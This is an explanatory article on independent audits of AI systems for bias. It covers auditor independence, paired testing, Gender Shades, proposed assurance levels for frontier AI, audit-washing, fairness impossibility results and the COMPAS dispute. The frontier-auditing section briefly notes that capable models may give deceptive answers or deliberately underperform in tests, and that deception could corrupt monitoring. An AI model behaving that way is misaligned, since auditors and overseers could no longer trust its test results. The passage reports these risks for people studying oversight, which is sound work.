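# Independent audits of AI systems for bias and unstated assumptions: what they can and cannot establish

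## What an AI audit is, and what it means to call a system biased

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against a stated claim, expectation or standard, which might come from the developer, a law or a professional body. The system might screen job applicants, set insurance prices, rank search results or answer questions in a chat window. An auditor collects evidence of how the system behaves and reports how closely that behavior matches the claim. Many audits look for bias, and some look for assumptions that the developer never wrote down.

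Almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021). Stricter definitions require a standard to judge the system against. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, adopts such a definition from a recent book by a group of researchers who sign as the Marquand House Collective: "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, likewise limit an audit to comparing a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations, and they leave open-ended questions about its wider effects to other kinds of study. Danaé Metaxa, one of the book's authors, describes a narrower practice in an interview, Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). In this practice, auditors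 probe a system from outside and infer from its outputs how it works, typically without the company's cooperation. A company under a financial audit has to hand over its records, and Metaxa hopes that regulators will put AI companies under a similar duty.

Developers also test their own systems, often with the same calculations. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's checks of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance". In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, found merits in both internal and independent evaluations. Insiders have the relevant material at hand, and their methods were more mature at the time. But they may go easier on the company, and the public often never sees their findings. Requiring companies to publish these findings could backfire by giving them a reason to look less hard for problems.

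Auditors classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone acting for them examines a supplier, as when a city tests face recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an outside body, such as a certification firm or a government agency, carries out the examination. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes this scheme. ISO has since replaced that edition, but its draft of the new one (2025) keeps the scheme unchanged.

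The scheme is harder to apply when the audited company pays the outside body. Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, and Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves that label for organisations with no contract with the developer, which would make the Myanmar assessment a second-party audit. It is simplest to define a third-party audit as one by a body that neither built nor uses the system, and to treat who pays that body as a separate question.

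An auditor is independent if she neither built the system nor stands to gain from the verdict, and impartial if she favors neither result. The Supreme Court of Canada made the same distinction for judges in the 1985 Valente case. According to Beaudoin's *The Valente Case* (2015), the court treated impartiality as a state of mind and independence as a matter of status, which it assessed by looking at judges' tenure, financial security and control over the running of the court. An auditor can have either quality without the other. A researcher with no money at stake may still be eager to find fault with the company, and an employee may judge her own firm's product fairly.

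Rule-makers cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind, so they mostly regulate the auditor's stake in the outcome and hope that fairness follows. ISO calls independence "the basis for the impartiality of the audit". New York City's law on automated hiring tools (2021) requires a "bias audit", defined as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". But the city's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), disqualifies auditors only for a job with the employer or the vendor, a past role in developing, distributing or using the tool, or a financial interest in either company.

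### From matched pairs to algorithm audits

The usual way of testing for discrimination predates the AI systems now being audited. Since the 1960s, fair housing groups in the United States have sent out pairs of testers who present the same finances and circumstances but differ in one characteristic, such as race. Each tester approaches the same agent and records what happens. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) took the method national in 1977. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reports that 300 Black and 300 white testers answered newspaper advertisements in 40 metropolitan areas that year. By 2012 the design had grown to 8,047 paired tests. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports that white testers in the rental market were 9 percentage points more likely than Black testers to hear about more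 available units. Agents sometimes favour one tester by chance, so the analysts subtract the tests in which the minority tester did better from those in which the white tester did. Economists ran the same experiment on employers by post. In a study that Vecchione and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each and varied the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names.

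Latanya Sweeney applied the idea to software in 2013. She looked up 2,184 names online and found that advertisements hinting at an arrest record appeared far more often beside Black-sounding names. Her test could not show why. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) explains that Google might have targeted the names deliberately, or users' searches and clicks might have produced the pattern. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms as a general programme of research. They noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across a market, whereas an algorithm audit usually investigates one company, which will probably resist. They sketched five designs: reading the code, collecting users' records, sending automated queries, running fake accounts by computer ("sock puppets"), and recruiting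 people as testers. They thought reading the code would reveal the least, because a program's behaviour depends on the data it runs on. They considered human testers the most promising, partly because automated queries and fake accounts risked breaking US computer crime law.

### Three meanings of bias

Sweeney's advertisements, the résumé callbacks and a thermometer that reads two degrees high are all "biased", but in different senses. No one can check an auditor's claim that a system is biased unless the auditor says which sense they mean.

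In statistics and engineering, bias is systematic error, meaning that a system misses the right answer in a regular pattern rather than at random. Finding it requires knowing the right answer. Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania compiled the abortion laws of all 50 US states, asked chatbots thousands of questions about them and checked the replies. Penn Engineering reports that accuracy averaged about 78%, ranging from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont. The error was systematic because accuracy was much lower for states with more restrictions.

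In discrimination research, bias means unequal treatment of groups. A paired test looks for it by comparing how an agent treats two matched testers from different groups. Researchers don't need to know how many flats the agent should have shown, only whether the two testers saw different numbers. However, the National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) acknowledges that testing cannot detect harm from a policy that a landlord applies uniformly. If a landlord rejects everyone below a certain income, for example, both testers get the same reply, even if the rule excludes far more of one group than another. US lawyers call this unequal effect disparate impact, and New York's bias audits must measure it. Equal treatment and equal results are therefore different standards, and researchers disagree about which measure of fairness an auditor should use.

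Bias can also mean departure from a chosen norm. American Airlines launched a reservation system called SABRE in 1960, and travel agents came to book most airlines' flights through it. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they tuned the ordering to favour the airline's own flights. Sandvig and colleagues recount that the top result was often a much longer and more expensive American flight. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the reason for building the system. The top flight could be described accurately, and the ordering did not single out any racial group. The complaint was that a booking screen ought to be neutral between airlines. Crandall rejected that norm, but the US Civil Aeronautics Board upheld it and in 1984 ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who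 asked.

The SABRE audit could measure how often American's flights came first. It could not, by measurement alone, show that they should not have.

### Access and unstated assumptions

An auditor can examine only what the company gives her access to. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, she can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activations (the values it computes while processing an input). With outside-the-box access, she can see the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Diakopoulos treats black-box access as the bare minimum, but people disagree about how much more an audit needs.

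Part of an auditor's work is to look for unstated assumptions, which are premises that a model's output depends on but its documentation does not declare. For example, the arrival time on a phone's map depends on guesses about how fast the driver will go and whether she will stop for petrol, but the screen shows only the time.

Assumptions of this kind can determine what an audit finds. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the product's default setting. Amazon had declared its recommended threshold, but its defence also depended on the assumption that police departments change the default. Vecchione and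 colleagues doubt that kind of assumption, citing research in which police fed such systems composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes. They conclude that auditors should test a system as people actually use it.

### A lender with known numbers

Real systems rarely come with a full set of right answers, so an invented example is useful for comparing methods. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay it, and in group B, 600 would. In both groups, the lender's model accepts 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

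For group A, 90% of 800 is 720, and 20% of the remaining 200 is 40, so the lender approves 760 loans. For group B, 90% of 600 is 540, and 20% of the remaining 400 is 80, so it approves 620.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, would not repay | 40 | 80 |
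| Approved in total | 760 | 620 |
| Refused, would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, would not repay | 160 | 320 |

A real lender could fill in only part of this table. It has repayment records only for the people it approved, not for the 240 applicants from group A and the 380 from group B whom it turned away.

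## Four views of what independent audits can achieve

An auditor outside the invented lender could send it test applications to estimate how often it approves people from each group, but she could not see its repayment records, which are themselves incomplete. Researchers and campaigners disagree about how useful an audit is under such limits. Some think outside tests are the best check available, because companies have reasons not to look for their own faults. Others think only an auditor with inside access to a company can give strong assurance. A third group worries that audits make systems look respectable when they should have been questioned harder. A fourth wants developers to declare their assumptions before anyone measures bias.

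One person can hold several of these views. Raji and colleagues, for example, argue for outside scrutiny, but they also call the lack of access the most significant weakness of current AI auditing and warn that companies can use good audit results to hide deeper failures.

### Outsiders look where companies would rather not

The main argument for outside auditors is that insiders have a conflict of interest. An employee who finds a serious fault has to report it to people who may lose money by fixing it. Raji and colleagues give two examples. Google dismissed researchers from its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later turned out to be central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Hiring a consultant does not remove the problem. HireVue, which sells software for assessing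 job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the audit's scope and handled the publicity. The auditors reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models.

Even an honest internal auditor may examine the wrong problems. Companies tend to audit for whatever worries their regulators and customers, so a firm that makes police software will put the needs of the police ahead of those of the people they stop. Internal teams also favour problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of focusing on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation and whether the product works at all.

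A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly complains that the developers of the most capable AI models evaluate the models' safety themselves and decide which failures the public hears about. It credits OpenAI and Anthropic for recently disclosing several incidents voluntarily, but argues that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system".

Raji and colleagues do not want to abolish internal audits. They concede that their evidence from other industries, including a randomised trial of how environmental auditors are paid, is selective. They also suspect that the features of a good audit depend on one another, so access, for example, may help only if the auditor is independent.

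### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that outsiders can change a product comes from tests of software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the companies gave accuracy figures on existing benchmarks in its documentation. The two benchmarks that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were skewed anyway, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

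The researchers therefore built a new test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave each face a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers combined these into two groups, the three lighter types and the three darker types. They compared error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The audit required only the access that any customer had.

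The products classified 88% to 94% of the whole test set correctly, which a company could have presented as good enough to sell. But they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were sharp and consistent and the members varied widely in skin type. They made this check because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Every error that Microsoft's product made on the South African faces was on a darker-skinned woman. The test could not show what caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the whole cause, and that the training data might have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

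In December 2017 they sent the paper to the three companies without the company names, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same faces, which no one had shared with any company, and added products from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

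| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate with every product. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of them and none of the lighter-skinned men; IBM's and Face++'s products had similar error rates a year earlier. Overall error also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies named in 2018, so narrowing the gap had not made their products less accurate.

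IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is fairly good evidence that the publicity caused the improvement. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos adds less than it seems to. Nobody had run this test on those two products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study, so the two were not a random sample. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, published alongside a later version of the paper, accepts that the results do not prove that the audit caused the companies to act.

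It is also unclear whether the improvement extended beyond the audit's test set or to other tasks. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that *Gender Shades* contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its product to it. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, examined 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

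The gap between IBM's own result and the outside one supports the case for outside auditors better than the headline result does. IBM rebuilt the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces for which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%. Both figures might be calculated correctly, but without an outside test the public would have seen only IBM's.

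### Assurance from inside the company

Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to know whether a fault existed, and a customer's access was enough to find out. An auditor who wants to show that a system has no serious fault has a harder job, because there may be faults in anything she did not test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors cannot provide that kind of assurance using only public information and publicly available products. They write about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Their main concerns are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. They do not focus on discrimination, but much of their reasoning applies to it too.

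An outsider who reads a company's published test results usually does not know the exact conditions of the tests, whether the results hold in other settings, or whether the company left out unfavorable ones. Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to get worse, because companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally and may withhold details that would help criminals. As systems come to combine several interacting models, outsiders will also be able to learn less from the final output about how the system produced it. More capable models may also give deceptive answers or deliberately underperform in tests.

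They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses what she examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. Suppose the invented lender uses a separate model for existing customers. A clean report on the main model would not be evidence about the other. Or the lender might change its approval threshold a week after the auditor leaves. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a chatbot that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still help carry them out inside software that chains many small steps. A company might also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards.

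Brundage and colleagues do not think every audit has to rule out all of this. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit rules out. In the table, "gray-box" access means a partial view of a model's internals, and a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level | Length and access | What it could catch | What it could miss |
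| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
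| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

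At AAL-1, an auditor who takes the company's own statements largely at face value might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-3, she could report that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. By a very rough estimate, AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They hoped AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

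The table is a proposal, and its last two columns record expert judgment about what each kind of audit would find. To test that judgment, someone would have to plant faults in a company's systems and see which audits caught them. But wherever the exact boundaries between levels fall, an auditor who relies on documents the company selected cannot rule out that it selected them to mislead her.

By September 2026, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, chief executives of frontier AI companies had committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI, a research organisation whose staff also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, wants these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. GovAI would start with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those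 agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

Others doubt that placing auditors inside the company solves the problem. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need above all to talk to staff, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both were responding to a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which evaluators could publish their findings but Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because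 it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects the company to redact for commercial and political reasons.

Access to a system helps an auditor understand it but may also make her less impartial. The outsiders who tested face analysis products knew far less about them, but they did not need the companies' permission to publish.

### Audits that excuse what they examine

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Tréhu worry more about what companies do with audit results than about what auditors can see. They use "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for cases in which a company claims credit for an audit without doing the work. A bad audit is then worse than none, because it can deflect attention from the harm it was supposed to reduce. They write that one common way to audit-wash is for a company to audit itself without clear standards.

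Outside checks can fail in the same way. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme, which measures the company against its own goals. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it during the same period in cases suggesting it had broken federal wiretapping law. Raji and colleagues also describe how Clearview AI, which sells face recognition built on photographs gathered from the internet, used an audit's reputation in its advertising. The company claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups "according to the ACLU's facial ...". The claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained the photographs.

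Goodman and Tréhu's longest example is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer, led it. In their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the recommendations. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change compared the report to "a road map without a vehicle".

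This case supports a slightly different criticism from Goodman and Tréhu's. The auditors were independent enough to embarrass Facebook, which had hired them, and their report produced damning headlines, so it is hard to call the audit a whitewash. But the auditors had no power to make Facebook act. Gender Shades had no legal force either, yet the companies responded. Perhaps that was because they could fix the fault with a better product, whereas the civil rights auditors objected to decisions about political speech that Facebook wanted to keep making. If so, publicity works best on faults that a company has no strong reason to keep.

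In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane and colleagues compare audits by regulators, law firms, campaigners, journalists, academics and consultancies, and find that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Bogen and colleagues warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Their example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which they think covers too little to change employers' behavior much.

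In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) point out that most technical audits begin after an institution has decided what its system is for. An auditor can then confirm that error rates are equal across groups in a welfare system whose purpose is punitive. The risk, which they call "bias laundering", is that an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor's approval gives the target an authority that the original choice never had. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Their main example is a US health-care algorithm that ranked patients by expected cost when the aim was to find the sickest.

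Ragnedda and Ruiu want every consequential audit to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. The answers would include the alternatives the institution considered, what would happen without automation, and burdens that a fairness score leaves out, such as the hours applicants spend on appeals. They want these questions added to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, and they want affected communities to have a say in a system's objective before deployment.

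These questions still matter after a successful audit. IBM responded to Gender Shades partly by assembling a more diverse set of face photographs from Flickr. The photographs had permissive copyright licences, but the people in them had not agreed to help train face recognition. An auditor who checked only the gap in error rates would have recorded an improvement and missed the lack of consent.

Still, an auditor who questions a system's purpose needs some authority for her answer. She can measure whether a lender refuses more good borrowers from one group than from another. But it is up to voters, courts or legislators to decide whether a welfare agency should investigate claimants automatically, and an auditor exceeds her role if she decides this herself. Ragnedda and Ruiu's four questions partly avoid this difficulty, since answering them mostly means recording who made the decisions and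 whether anyone can challenge them.

### Declaring the assumptions first

A related view places the problem earlier, in what the numbers are taken to mean. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), observe that many of the qualities AI systems appear to measure, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, can't be observed directly. Developers infer them from things they can record, such as test scores or arrests, and the inference rests on assumptions. If these are wrong, the system can harm people even though it predicts the recorded quantity accurately. Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness scores also rest on assumptions, because people disagree about what fairness means.

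The example of the invented lender states how many people in each group would repay, but those numbers depend on how "repay" is defined. A borrower who clears the debt a year late might or might not count as having repaid. If people in group B more often have irregular incomes and pay late, a strict definition would lower their figure of 600 and widen the difference between the groups. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore report different results from identical records, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

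Banks have long examined their own models with similar aims. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of loss from models that are wrong or misused. They asked banks to check a model's design and assumptions, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Reviewers were to be independent of the model's developers and have enough knowledge and standing to force changes, but they could be the bank's own employees. Model validation therefore differs from a third-party audit, and people who favour outside scrutiny might reasonably distrust it. But it requires checking whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose, which black-box tests tend to skip.

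An auditor also needs to state where her standard comes from. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with a question such as whether an advertising platform breaks the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) likewise argues for continuing evaluation grounded in law instead of one-off or purely technical tests. A statute gives the auditor a standard she did not invent, but it limits her to wrongs that legislators have already recognised.

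Gender Shades is a useful test of how much declaration an audit needs. The companies never documented whether their products were meant to detect sex or gender identity, so Buolamwini and Gebru had to choose their own labels. They recorded whether people would perceive each politician as a woman or a man. Few readers will think that the gap between 34.7% and 0.3% in IBM's results depends on that choice. When the difference is this large and the task this simple, an auditor can report a fault before anyone has settled the definitions. IBM's later figure of 3.46%, however, depended on leaving out the faces about which the software was less confident, and a reader who did not know this would have been misled. Assumptions seem to matter most when the measured difference is small, when the target stands in for something else, or when the company chose the method of counting.

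### Where the four views disagree

- Can tests of a system's outputs show that it is free of serious bias, or can they only reveal particular faults?
- Will a company fix a fault because an auditor has published it, or only when someone has the power to compel it?
- Does working inside a company improve an auditor's judgment more than it endangers her impartiality?
- Should an auditor accept the objective that a company or government has chosen for its system?
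- Which assumptions must a developer declare before a measured difference between groups counts as evidence of bias?

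## Whether bias can be measured without choosing a standard

Suppose an auditor had the invented lender's whole table, including the outcomes a real lender never sees, so she knew exactly who would repay. She could still report that the model treats the two groups equally, that it is hard on group B, or that it is too easy on group B, and the arithmetic behind each report would be correct.

She would find equal treatment if she compared people who behave the same way. The model approves 90% of good borrowers (the true positive rate) and 20% of bad borrowers (the false positive rate) in each group. She would find a disadvantage for group B if she compared selection rates, which are 76% for group A and 62% for group B. She would find leniency toward group B if she looked only at approved loans. Of the 760 approved applicants from group A, 720 (95%) repay, compared with 540 of the 620 (87%)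 from group B. A refused applicant from group A might conclude that the lender applies a lower standard to group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Who seems worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | Neither |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | Neither |
| Selection rate | 76% | 62% | Group B |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 87.1% | Group A |

An audit measures how far a system departs from a standard, and someone has to choose the standard first. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, has chosen one based on selection rates. It looks for an impact ratio below 0.8, a test known as the four-fifths rule. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference in selection rates between groups must also be statistically significant,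 meaning that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lender's impact ratio is 62/76, or 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so it would pass if the rule covered loans. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the usual test statistic is 6.8 and the EEOC's threshold is 1.96. With 13 fewer approvals in group B, the ratio would drop below 0.8 and the lender would fail. The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and no calculation could show that it should have been 0.85.

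### Why the measures cannot all agree

The measures disagree because 80% of group A would repay and only 60% of group B would. Statisticians call these figures base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects a group's base rate, *p*, with its error rates and its predictive value (PPV), which for the lender is the share of approved applicants who repay:

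false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate

For group A this is 4 × (40/720) × 0.9, and for group B 1.5 × (80/540) × 0.9. Both equal 0.2, as expected. The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any system that gives yes-or-no answers. If *p* differs between two groups, at least one of the other quantities must differ too. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a lender so cautious that it never makes a bad loan.

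The lender could try to equalize the last row of the table, so that approved borrowers from group B are as likely to repay as those from group A, while still approving 90% of the good borrowers in each group. By the formula, it would have to cut its false positive rate in group B from 20% to 7.5%, approving 30 bad borrowers there instead of 80. It would then approve 570 people from group B, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The lender could instead equalize selection rates by approving 760 people from each group, but at most 79% of those approved from group B would repay, because the group has only 600 good borrowers.

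Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions that most people would want such a system to meet. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 70% should repay. The other two are that good borrowers in one group should get the same average score as good borrowers in the other, and that the same should hold for bad borrowers. A system can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly.

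The lender example shows why. Let good borrowers have an average score of *x* and bad borrowers an average score of *y* in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group must equal its base rate. So 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.8 in group A, and 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6 in group B. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means every good borrower scores 100% and every bad one scores 0%.

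Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to loan officers as well as software because it does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

A perfect model, one that approved exactly the people who would repay, would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.75, so it would fail the four-fifths rule, which the lender's existing, worse model passes. This is not necessarily a defect in the rule. A regulator might care about selection rates because she suspects that past discrimination caused the difference in repayment, or because she does not trust the repayment data. But she would need to argue for that on grounds other than the figures in the table.

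### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of this theory grew out of a public argument about a program called COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, which sold it, described scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the scores that Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

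ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe had told users in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The table shows their results and the base rates calculated from their counts.

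| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two rows of error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company relied on the last row, which showed that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. It also accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in base rates.

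Both sets of figures were correct, and Chouldechova's formula explains how they could both be. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a score that is equally reliable for both groups must make unequal errors. If COMPAS had been as reliable for white defendants as for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of reoffenders, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. By this rough estimate, most of the gap ProPublica reported was unavoidable once Northpointe had chosen its standard.

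ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies that the reporters had overlooked base rates. They had run a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and whether the defendant went on to reoffend, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. They had also counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, and the disparity in false positives grew to about three to one. These are useful checks on the arithmetic, but adjusting for whether someone later reoffended is largely another way of comparing error rates, so it could not show that error rates were the right thing to compare.

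In one of its replies, ProPublica wrongly concluded that white defendants with a higher-risk score were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with one. It based this on the fact that such a score raised the odds of reoffending by a factor of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But white defendants started from a lower base rate, and ProPublica's own table shows that 59% of those with a higher-risk score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with one.

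Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica's two-year sample had kept too many reoffenders. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from about 45% to 36% and lowers the predictive values. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because an auditor calculates the first only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders. A seemingly serious data error may therefore change one side's evidence while barely affecting the other's.

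Which standard should have applied depends partly on how the court uses a score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if scores were not calibrated, judges would have a reason to read the same number differently for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high score brings a longer sentence. If the extra time were 12 months, ProPublica's false positive rates would imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. If a high score brought drug treatment or help with housing instead, the same error would look more like a benefit. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and the COMPAS case supports this view fairly well.

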